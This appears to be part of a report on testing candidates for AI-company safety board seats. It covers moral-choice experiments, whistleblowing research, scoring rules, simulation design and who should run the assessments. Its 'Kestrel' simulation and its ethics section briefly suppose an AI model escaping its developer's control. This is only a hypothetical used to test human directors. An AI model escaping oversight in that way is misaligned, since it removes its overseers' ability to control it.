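Neither experiment can answer this, since different people made the imagined and the real choices. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested the same people twice. Their students first answered ten versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to harm one person in order to save several. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the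 five mice would get a very painful shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.)

Only 16% of these students left the button alone, compared with 34% of another 83 students who only imagined the cages. So people aren't always more selfish when a decision is real. Compared with people who imagined the choice, more of those who faced it let a stranger suffer when they could gain money, but more acted to reduce the total harm when they had nothing to gain.

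The students' answers to the ten written dilemmas did not significantly predict whether they pressed the real button. The answers did predict how quickly students pressed it, among those who did, and how much doubt and discomfort students felt about their choice. Among students who only imagined the mice, the written answers also predicted the choice itself. A committee that runs two written exercises and sees the same candidates do well in both could therefore wrongly take the agreement as evidence about real decisions.

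But the 2018 result is weaker than it sounds. Higher scores on the written dilemmas went with 1.35 times the odds of pressing the real button, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.7. For the imagined button the figure was 2.14, well inside that range, so the experiment can't rule out that the written answers predicted both choices equally well. A further analysis by Bostyn and colleagues favoured no link by about 5.6 to 1. In a published comment, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford also point out that the experiment replaced human victims with mice.

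A larger follow-up used people, and this time the shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a preprint covering two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. Answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what participants did. Bostyn's article for general readers, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". The follow-up deserves more weight than the 2018 experiment, so people's answers in a test probably do predict what they will do, but only weakly.

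*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral judgment, offers a more hopeful explanation of why people chose differently with real mice than with imagined ones. People may weigh the options in the same way both times but be readier to act when the situation is real. If that shift is similar for everyone, a test would still rank candidates in roughly the right order.

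Research on whistleblowers comes closer to the workplace. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, totalling 18,781 people. The characteristics of the person, the organisation and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report it than to whether they did. A committee that selects directors for these personal characteristics will therefore be less successful at finding people who speak up than people who say they would.

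Some writers have compared the factors associated with intending to blow the whistle and with actually doing it, and concluded that intentions don't predict whistleblowing at all. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, objects that study after study repeats this claim without evidence. The objection is fair, because such comparisons don't track whether the people who intend to report wrongdoing later do so.

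A personality questionnaire is unlikely to show how a candidate would act in a real decision. In Amsterdam, the students who obeyed, those who refused and those who reported the study did not differ significantly on any of six personality traits, including honesty and humility. Measures of empathy, moral identity and antisocial tendencies did not predict which students pressed the button in the mouse experiment. The Amsterdam groups were small, with 21 students who refused and 14 who reported, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but a committee choosing one director would need a larger one.

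### Candidates who prepare and candidates who guess

Some candidates will also try to look better than they are, which psychologists call impression management. It ranges from choosing one's best story, which every sensible candidate does, to inventing one. A consultant can supply likely questions and polish the answers. An AI model can do much of this cheaply, for example by playing an impatient chief executive twenty times in an evening and criticising each reply.

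Preparation can teach a candidate the skill the committee wants. If she practises asking what a test could have missed until she does it well on a case she has never seen, it doesn't matter that she learned it last week. Coaching does more damage in an interview, where a prepared story can pass for real experience. Asking for details may not expose a false story, because a chatbot can invent those too, so the committee should try to check an important story with someone who was there.

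When an exercise tests how a candidate handles launch pressure, the harder problem is that she may guess what the assessors want. If she realises five minutes into the Kestrel simulation that they are watching whether she gives in, she can decide not to, and her score will then reflect her insight into the exercise.

Directors have to work out why the chief executive has put an item last on the agenda, or why the head of safety has gone quiet, and a person who quickly sees the purpose of a test may be good at this too. But she could use the same skill to work out what the chief executive wants and give it to him.

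A committee can reduce the advantage of guessing which behaviours it will score by telling every candidate what they are. All the candidates will then try to show those behaviours, so the test will measure maximum performance even more than before. The gain in fairness seems to justify this, provided that nobody treats a high score as a description of how the candidate usually behaves.

### What a simulation leaves out

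The participants in Cambridge could gain at most £200. A director who owns $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if a delay cut their price by 5%. She may also have known the chief executive for 15 years, and their children may be friends. If she objects too often, she may lose her seat, as most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman did. A simulation can describe these stakes in a briefing note, but the candidate's choices in it won't put her shares, friendships or reputation at risk.

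Real boards also give way through small concessions over many months, which a two-hour exercise can't reproduce. In March, a committee might let the safety team run eight days of tests instead of ten, because tests on the last two days rarely find anything. In June it might treat eight days as normal and agree to six. By November four days could seem reasonable, although the same directors would have refused it in March.

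It is unclear how much escalating requests gradually matters. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told people to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing a test. About 30% made all of them, compared with the 76.5% who wrote the message in the later experiment, where people received a single request. But insulting someone face to face is harder than writing to absent friends, and neither experiment lasted longer than an afternoon.

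A test leaves out some pressures that would make a director firmer in a real decision, such as possible lawsuits, a vote recorded in the minutes and the risk that real people could be hurt. A candidate who carelessly approves a fictional launch might take more trouble over a real one, so the committee can't assume that every candidate is at her best in the test.

### Making the exercise more like the real thing

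FeldmanHall and colleagues also tried to close the gap between imagined and real choices by giving new groups increasingly realistic versions of the imagined task. The first was a longer written description, and the second had participants work through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, participants met the stranger and felt the mild shock, but knew that the money and the stranger's shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and in the third version they kept about as much as the people with real money.

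This suggests that a committee should use concrete details and a series of small decisions, and let the candidate meet the people her decision would affect. Asking "What would you do if the chief executive pressed you to launch?" is like giving the short written description, while the Kestrel meeting is closer to the third version. However, only 15 people did the third version, and they were not the people who made the real choices. The result shows that a realistic exercise can bring out the right behaviour from a group, but it does not show that the exercise can identify which members would behave well.

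Three other changes should help:

- **Real time pressure.** The organisers should hand over the last document ten minutes before the decision and refuse to extend the deadline.
- **A likeable chief executive.** Many people find it fairly easy to oppose a bully. The role-player could have lunch with the candidate first, take an interest in her work and tell her about a worry of his own, so that she is reluctant to disappoint him.
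- **A cost to dissent.** The agenda could include a second item that the candidate cares about, such as a bigger budget for the testing team, which she can't get without the chief executive's vote. If she opposes him on the launch, he becomes noticeably less keen on the budget.

The committee could also use real money. It might promise £1,000 to a charity of the candidate's choice and deduct £200 for each day she delays the launch. In the opposite scenario, where the chief executive wants to wait, it would deduct the money if she launched. The sums are tiny compared with a director's shares, and a rich candidate may not care. But she would still be giving something up, and the assessors could see whether the loss affected her estimate of the danger.

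Ethics limits how far a committee can deceive a candidate. The Amsterdam researchers lied to their students only after running eight pilot tests with 92 people and getting approval from a university ethics board. They let participants withdraw without penalty and explained everything afterwards. A candidate can't withdraw so freely, because she may not get the job if she leaves the exercise. It would be wrong to make her believe that a real model had escaped, or to have an executive secretly test her over dinner. It would also be foolish, since she may soon join a committee that relies on the company to report incidents truthfully.

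Candidates should know in advance that the exercise is fictional and that the role-players will press them, and they should be able to stop it. Telling them this may weaken the exercise less than the committee fears, since the third version of the Cambridge task worked without deceiving anyone about the shocks.

### What the candidate has done before

Evidence of a candidate's past decisions avoids many of these problems. If she once delayed a drug trial against her chairman's wishes, she took a real risk, and nobody was scoring her. A former colleague can also describe how she behaved over several years, which no exercise can show.

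With the candidate's permission, the committee should speak to someone she has opposed as well as to her own referees, because she will choose referees who like her. It can ask this person the interview's follow-up questions about a past disagreement, and also ask what she lost by objecting and what she did the next time the two of them disagreed.

The last question matters because one act of courage may not predict another. In Bostyn's follow-up, participants faced the same choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to share the pain out fairly. He writes that their first decision gave no indication of their second. Two-thirds made the same choice again, but if about four in five people choose to redirect the shock each time, about that many would repeat their choice by chance. A director has no reason to share out pain, but she may think similarly. After stopping one launch, she may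 feel that she has used up her colleagues' patience and let the next one through.

References also miss some kinds of dissent. Nine of the 14 students in Amsterdam who reported the study had first written the message that the experimenter wanted, so someone who saw only the message would have called them obedient. A director may similarly say little in a meeting and telephone the auditor afterwards, so the committee should ask what she did after the meeting as well as what she said in it.

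Dissent can also damage the record a committee normally looks for. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange cite research in which at least half of whistleblowers lost their jobs. A sudden departure may therefore be a sign of courage, and a chief executive may give a glowing reference to a director who never caused him trouble. The committee should find out the reason for a departure or a glowing reference before counting it for or against a candidate.

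A reference check should focus more on what people did than on explanations of why they did it. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a survey of 150 people from many professions, who were consistently poor at predicting what leads people to report wrongdoing. They overestimated the influence of the organisation's features and underestimated that of loyalty and concern for others. A referee who is confident that the candidate spoke up because the company had an open culture may be just as mistaken.

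Many good candidates will have no example of dissent, or none they are free to share. The committee should then record that it has no evidence about past dissent, and not treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the candidate would give way.

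## Combining the results and deciding who decides

By this stage a committee may have interview ratings, scores from two or three exercises, probability estimates from the simulation and a former colleague's account of an old argument. It has to combine these into a single decision about the candidate, and how it does so affects how often it chooses well. The choice of who runs the test also matters, because it affects whether a director who would say no is appointed.

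### Adding up the scores or talking them over

A committee can combine scores by a fixed rule, deciding beforehand how much each score counts and then using the same calculation for every candidate. Alternatively, the members can read everything, discuss the candidate and agree on an overall impression.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods across 17 studies. In each study, experts and a rule made predictions about the same kind of people from much the same information, though the experts often had more. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with later outcomes.

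| What they predicted | Fixed rule | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Career advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Results in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, the rule improved prediction by more than half. (Kuncel and colleagues did not correct these correlations for range restriction or for disagreement between supervisors, so they are not comparable with the validity figures given earlier.)

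Some of the rules had an advantage because researchers calculated their weights from the same people whose performance the rules then predicted. The figures in the table correct for part of this advantage. On the strictest estimate of how well the weights would work on a new group, the rule's figure for job performance falls to .40 and its lead in predicting advancement disappears.

An AI developer has no record of past directors from which to calculate weights, so the most relevant studies are those in which the rule weighted every score equally. Five of the nine samples on job performance did this, and their average correlations with performance, weighted by sample size, were about .32 for the rule and .22 for the experts. In one of these samples, a group of assessors jointly judged 141 people, and their judgments correlated at .16 with later performance. The sum of the exercise scores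 correlated at .28, although the assessors had also seen ability test results that were not included in the sum.

Experts seem to do worse mainly because they are inconsistent. A committee member may give the most weight to the interview for one candidate and to the role-play for the next. When researchers estimate the weights an expert uses on average and apply them to every case, the resulting formula usually predicts better than the expert. Experts notice things that a formula leaves out, but on average their errors reduce accuracy more than these insights improve it.

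The evidence comes from only seventeen studies, and none appears to concern company directors. In one sample of 38 students, the faculty's ratings predicted better than the rule, at .74 against .54. A committee might also object that an AI director's job changes too fast for any formula. Kuncel and colleagues reply that a weighted total still works well when the weights are somewhat wrong, unless a quality that used to help performance starts to harm it, which they say nobody has observed. That is reassuring for ordinary jobs, but the research hardly covers jobs this new.

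On this evidence, a committee should use a simple rule. Neumann et al. (2021) give the example of adding a test score, a grade and an interview rating with equal weights, and note that weights can also come from published research or from experts. Three committee members could each write down weights privately, then average them and fix the result before they meet anyone.

Suppose the committee settles on 40% for the interview and 30% each for the case exercise and the simulation. One candidate scores 4.2, 3.0 and 2.8, for a total of 3.4. Another scores 3.2, 3.9 and 3.8, for a total of 3.6. In a discussion, the first candidate might well win because everyone remembers her strong interview. The committee should also check how widely the scores vary. If interview ratings run from 1 to 5 and nearly everyone gets a 3 or a 4 for the case exercise, the interview will affect the ranking much more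 than the case exercise does, even if their weights are similar.

Discussion is still useful after the total is calculated. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that experts start from the calculated total, make only limited adjustments and record their reasons. A committee could limit adjustments to 0.3 points in either direction and make them only for facts that the scores don't already reflect, such as a candidate having been ill or having recognised the case.

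### When one failure overrides the total

A total score lets a candidate's strengths make up for her weaknesses. This is usually reasonable, but a candidate who scores 5 on five behaviours and 1 on holding her position against a chief executive still averages 4.3. A chief executive who knows she will vote for a launch anyway can ignore her questions, however good they are.

The clearest reason to override a director's total score is that the director made a decision the committee had already listed as wrong on any view of AI risk, such as hiding a finding from the auditor.

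A committee may also set a minimum score for a behaviour if neither colleagues nor training can make up for its absence. Standing by a position probably qualifies, because the safety committee may have only three or four members and nobody else can cast a director's vote for her. Reading a test report probably doesn't qualify, because a director can learn to do it and a colleague can explain the report to her until then.

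Each minimum will exclude some good candidates by chance. Suppose a good candidate has a 10% chance of falling below any one minimum through bad luck. With minimums for all six behaviours, she has a 47% chance of failing at least one. With a single minimum, her chance of failing is 10%, and if she fails only by falling below it in two separate exercises, the chance drops to about 1%. That last figure will be somewhat higher in practice, because a person who is tired in one exercise may be tired in the next. The committee should therefore set one or two minimums at most and confirm a failure before acting on it.

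### What the scores buy

Suppose half of all candidates would do well as directors, and the committee passes the half with the higher scores. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of passed candidates who do well is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the predictive validity and arcsin(r) is the angle whose sine is r.

The formula comes from plotting each candidate as a point, with her test score on the horizontal axis and everything the test misses on the vertical axis. Because the two are unrelated, the points form a round cloud. Everyone to the right of the centre passes, and these candidates fill an angle of 180 degrees. If the test is worthless, only the upper half of them do well, and they fill 90 degrees. If the test has some validity, r, a high score can make up for a small shortfall in the rest, so the angle grows by arcsin(r). For a validity of .42 it grows by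 about 25 degrees to 115, so 115/180, or 64%, of those who pass do well.

| What the committee uses | Validity | Passed candidates who do well |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0 | 50% |
| An assessment centre | .29 | 59% |
| A structured interview | .42 | 64% |
| Both | .45 | 65% |

The validities in the middle rows are the averages that Sackett and colleagues reported for ordinary jobs, so they are only a guide for directors. Even if they hold, the committee will make many mistakes. If it used a structured interview to choose 50 of 100 candidates, 32 of those 50 would do well, and it would reject 18 others who would also have done well.

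The last row assumes that scores on the two tests correlate at .3. With the best possible weights, their joint validity is then

√[(.42² + .29² − 2 × .42 × .29 × .3) ÷ (1 − .3²)] ≈ .45

Equal weights give .44, which is nearly as good.

The assessment centre adds little because it is the weaker test and partly repeats the interview: a candidate who reasons clearly tends to do well in both. Using both tests would raise the share to 67% if their scores were uncorrelated, but the assessment centre would add nothing if they correlated at .69. A second test therefore adds more if it measures something an interview can't. A simulated argument with a chief executive may do this better than a second conversation about evidence.

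Choosing from a longer list also helps. A committee that picks the top scorer from a shortlist of four has a 67% chance of choosing someone who does well if it uses the interview alone, and a 69% chance if it uses both tests.

In the original example, the second test yields about one more good director for every 80 people passed. A company that appoints two or three directors a year would take roughly 30 years to gain that one director. This is a small improvement for half a day's work by seven people, but it may be worthwhile because one bad vote on a dangerous model could do enormous damage. The exercises also give the committee details about a candidate that it can use in other ways.

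### Why nobody can check the tests on AI directors soon

A committee would prefer figures on how well the tests predict the performance of AI directors to figures for ordinary jobs. Suppose the six companies that signed the White House accord each appoint two directors a year, test them all and pool the results. After five years they have results for 60 directors, and the scores correlate at .30 with some agreed measure of performance.

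Statisticians find the margin of error by converting the correlation to a scale on which errors are symmetrical. On that scale, .30 becomes .31, with a standard error of 1/√57, or .13. Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back gives a 95% interval of about .05 to .51. If the true correlation were .05, 52% of passed candidates would do well, barely better than a coin toss. If it were .51, the figure would be 67%, which is better than the interview and assessment centre together. Narrowing the interval to between .20 and .40 would require assessing about 320 directors, which would take nearly 27 years.

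This is optimistic because it assumes every director provides useful evidence. If only 12 of the 60 face a serious dispute over a launch, a correlation of .30 among those 12 has an interval from −.33 to .75.

For rare and complex jobs, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors make specific, checkable predictions. An assessor might write, "In her first six months she will ask for at least one full test report", or "She will vote against management at least once in two years". Ten such predictions for each of 60 directors would provide 600 checks. These checks would not be independent and would mostly concern routine behaviour, but the companies could learn fairly quickly whether their assessors do better than guessing.

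### What to use the result for

Passing or failing a candidate on her score requires the strongest evidence, because the score must both predict performance and be precise enough to place her on the correct side of the pass mark. Suppose candidates' totals have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and a reliability of .67. A total of 3.4 then has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way, so a pass mark of 3.5 would separate candidates whose scores are too close to distinguish reliably. A committee that wants a pass mark should set it low enough to fail only clearly weak candidates, and use other evidence to choose among the rest.

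An appointment with conditions, such as training, needs different evidence. The committee has to know which weakness a candidate has, so it must use her score for a single behaviour, which is less reliable than her total. It also has to know that training works. A second test can mislead, because people who score badly partly through bad luck will usually improve anyway. If the reliability is .5, a candidate who scores one point below average can be expected to score only half a point below it the second time, even if the training had no effect. The committee should therefore not treat a small improvement as evidence that the training worked.

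A committee can also use the scores to build a balanced board. If each of four directors has an independent 40% chance of noticing a particular gap in a safety test, there is an 87% chance that at least one will notice it. If they all think alike, the chance stays at 40%. This is a good argument for appointing people with different strengths, but it assumes that the director who notices the gap will speak up and the others will listen, which a committee can't establish by testing directors individually. A board with one expert who defers to everyone and one director who is willing to object but can't follow the report may perform no better than either of them would alone.

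Using the test only for development requires the least evidence that it is accurate, because a wrong score may waste an afternoon of training but won't remove anyone from the board. Directors may also behave more naturally if nothing depends on the result. This only works if the company keeps its promise to use the scores for nothing else. If the chair looks up old scores when a director's term comes up for renewal, the next group of directors will try to impress the assessors.

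The current evidence supports using these assessments for development and training more than it supports setting a strict pass mark. However, a committee with one seat and four candidates must reject three of them, and structured scores are a better basis for that decision than an unstructured impression.

### Who could run the test

The nomination committee is the obvious choice to decide, because it knows what the board lacks and already makes the recommendation. However, its members may have little training in assessment, and some may owe their seats to the chief executive.

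An **outside assessor** has more practice and can compare a candidate with people at other companies. But the company pays the assessor and can hire someone else next year. Firms that evaluate AI models already have this problem, because the large developers can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

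One way to loosen this dependence comes from ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal regulation. In its final phase, a developer would choose one accredited body to check its safety practices and the government would assign another. The blueprint is not about directors, but a nomination committee could similarly hire one assessor and let someone else, such as a group of large shareholders, appoint the second. If the company's assessor kept giving higher marks to agreeable candidates, a comparison with the second assessor's scores would show it. The blueprint also leaves the final judgment on whether safety rules are adequate to the government. The assessors could likewise score the candidate and leave the appointment to the committee.

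An **industry standards body** could run the same test for several companies. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with others on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

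The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, for reporting incidents and for certifying auditors. Its reported tasks do not include testing directors, and according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

If it did take on directors, it would assess far more candidates than any one company and could collect the predictions and outcomes described above. It would also have some awkward ties. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, one of the people the planners considered as a scientific adviser sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

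Not every developer supports the standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Competition law may be another obstacle. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He would probably be even more suspicious of an arrangement that let rivals vet one another's directors.

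A **public regulator** could compel candidates to take part and would not depend on the companies for fees. None seems close to testing directors' judgment of AI risk. The US Congress has passed none of the federal proposals on frontier AI, and the state laws listed in Tam's *United States* deal with matters such as safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 30 November for a law that would let the government block training or releases. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summarizes his proposals without mentioning directors.

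Other countries are no closer. Australia plans a regulator with "significant penalties", but the duties it has announced concern security, evaluation and reporting, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

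A regulator also needs money and independence. The American government's testing centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A government that could reject a company's directors might use that power against its critics.

For now, then, the practical choice is a nomination committee working with outside assessors, at least one of whom the company did not pick.

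### A chief executive who wants agreeable directors

A chief executive can also learn from a test for independent judgment which candidates would oppose him, and he may use the results to keep them off the board. Without falsifying a score, he can remark that the candidate who stood firm "wasn't very collaborative", or suggest after seeing the results that the interview should count for more. He can also choose who gets on the shortlist before the test. If all four candidates are his friends, the board will probably get a director who is friendly to him, even if the test is perfect.

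The chief executive should not choose the assessors, brief the person who plays him in the exercises or see anyone's scores before the committee has decided. He can meet the candidates and give his opinion in writing, since the board has to work with him and he may know something relevant. The committee should find some of the candidates itself and record who proposed each one.

The committee should also keep a list of every time it departed from the calculated total. If it preferred the person who scored lower on holding a position in all of five departures, chance alone would produce that pattern only once in 32 times. Since five departures could take years, someone outside the committee, such as the lead independent director, should read the written reasons for each one as it happens.

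### Assessors who want one view of AI risk

Assessors may reward directors who share their opinion of AI. A committee can detect some of this bias by having one assessor who is worried about AI risk and one who is sceptical of it mark the same recordings, but the people who write the exercise can also introduce bias before any marking begins.

In the Kestrel simulation, specialists agree beforehand how strong each piece of news is. Suppose a candidate hears about the odd traffic and raises her estimate of an escape from 10% to 25%, which triples the odds. If the specialists decided that this news should multiply the odds by eight, her response score is 0.5, and she has barely moved enough. If they decided on two, her score is 1.6, and the assessors mark her down for over-reacting. The committee should therefore consult both specialists who expect AI systems to escape and specialists who dismiss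 the idea, because choosing only one group partly decides who will pass.

A biased test at one company affects one board, but a biased test from an industry body would affect every company the body served, and no board would be left with a different outlook to catch the error. If such a body ever gets involved in testing directors, it would do better to set standards for how companies test than to write a single exam for all of them.

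### Secrecy, feedback and appeal

Candidates should know which behaviours count, but the scenarios have to stay secret. Publishing the criteria may affect who applies. Kuncel and colleagues cite a study in which law school applicants who knew their chances of admission mostly avoided schools for which they were under- or overqualified. A company that says it wants directors who will oppose the chief executive may deter some candidates who would hate doing so, which does it little harm.

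A scenario gets harder to keep secret as more people see it. A company that fills two seats a year from shortlists of four shows its scenario to eight people. If six companies shared the scenario, 48 people a year would see it, and many of them would know one another. A shared test would need several scenarios of equal difficulty, and the organisers can check whether two are equally difficult by giving both to the same volunteers.

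The need to protect confidential safety information is a stronger reason for using invented companies such as Calder. A real report on a dangerous capability might help someone misuse the model, and three of the four candidates who read it will never join the board. If the committee shows candidates real documents before an interview, it should remove technical details that could help an attacker and ask for a confidentiality agreement. Because the assessment tests willingness to speak up, the agreement should say explicitly that candidates may still report a danger to the authorities.

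Candidates also have confidential information to protect. A good story about standing up to a chairman may involve an accident that a former employer never made public, so the interviewer should remind candidates to leave out anything they are obliged to keep confidential.

Everyone who takes the test should get feedback, including the person who is appointed. Useful feedback describes what the assessors saw, for example "You asked the auditor what he had not tested, but you dropped your condition when the chief executive mentioned the customer." The assessors can give this detail without sharing the scoring guide or the documents they held back.

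An unsuccessful candidate should also be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the assessment. Bank supervisors' experience suggests that few candidates will do so. The appeal should cover verifiable errors, such as an assessor who misheard an answer, a role-player who departed from his instructions or an undisclosed friendship with a rival candidate. It should not reconsider whether she deserved a 3 or a 4, because a third opinion is no more accurate than the first two.

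If a mistake affected her performance, raising her score would mean guessing how she might have done without it. A new exercise with different assessors is fairer, and the committee should leave two or three weeks for it before announcing an appointment.
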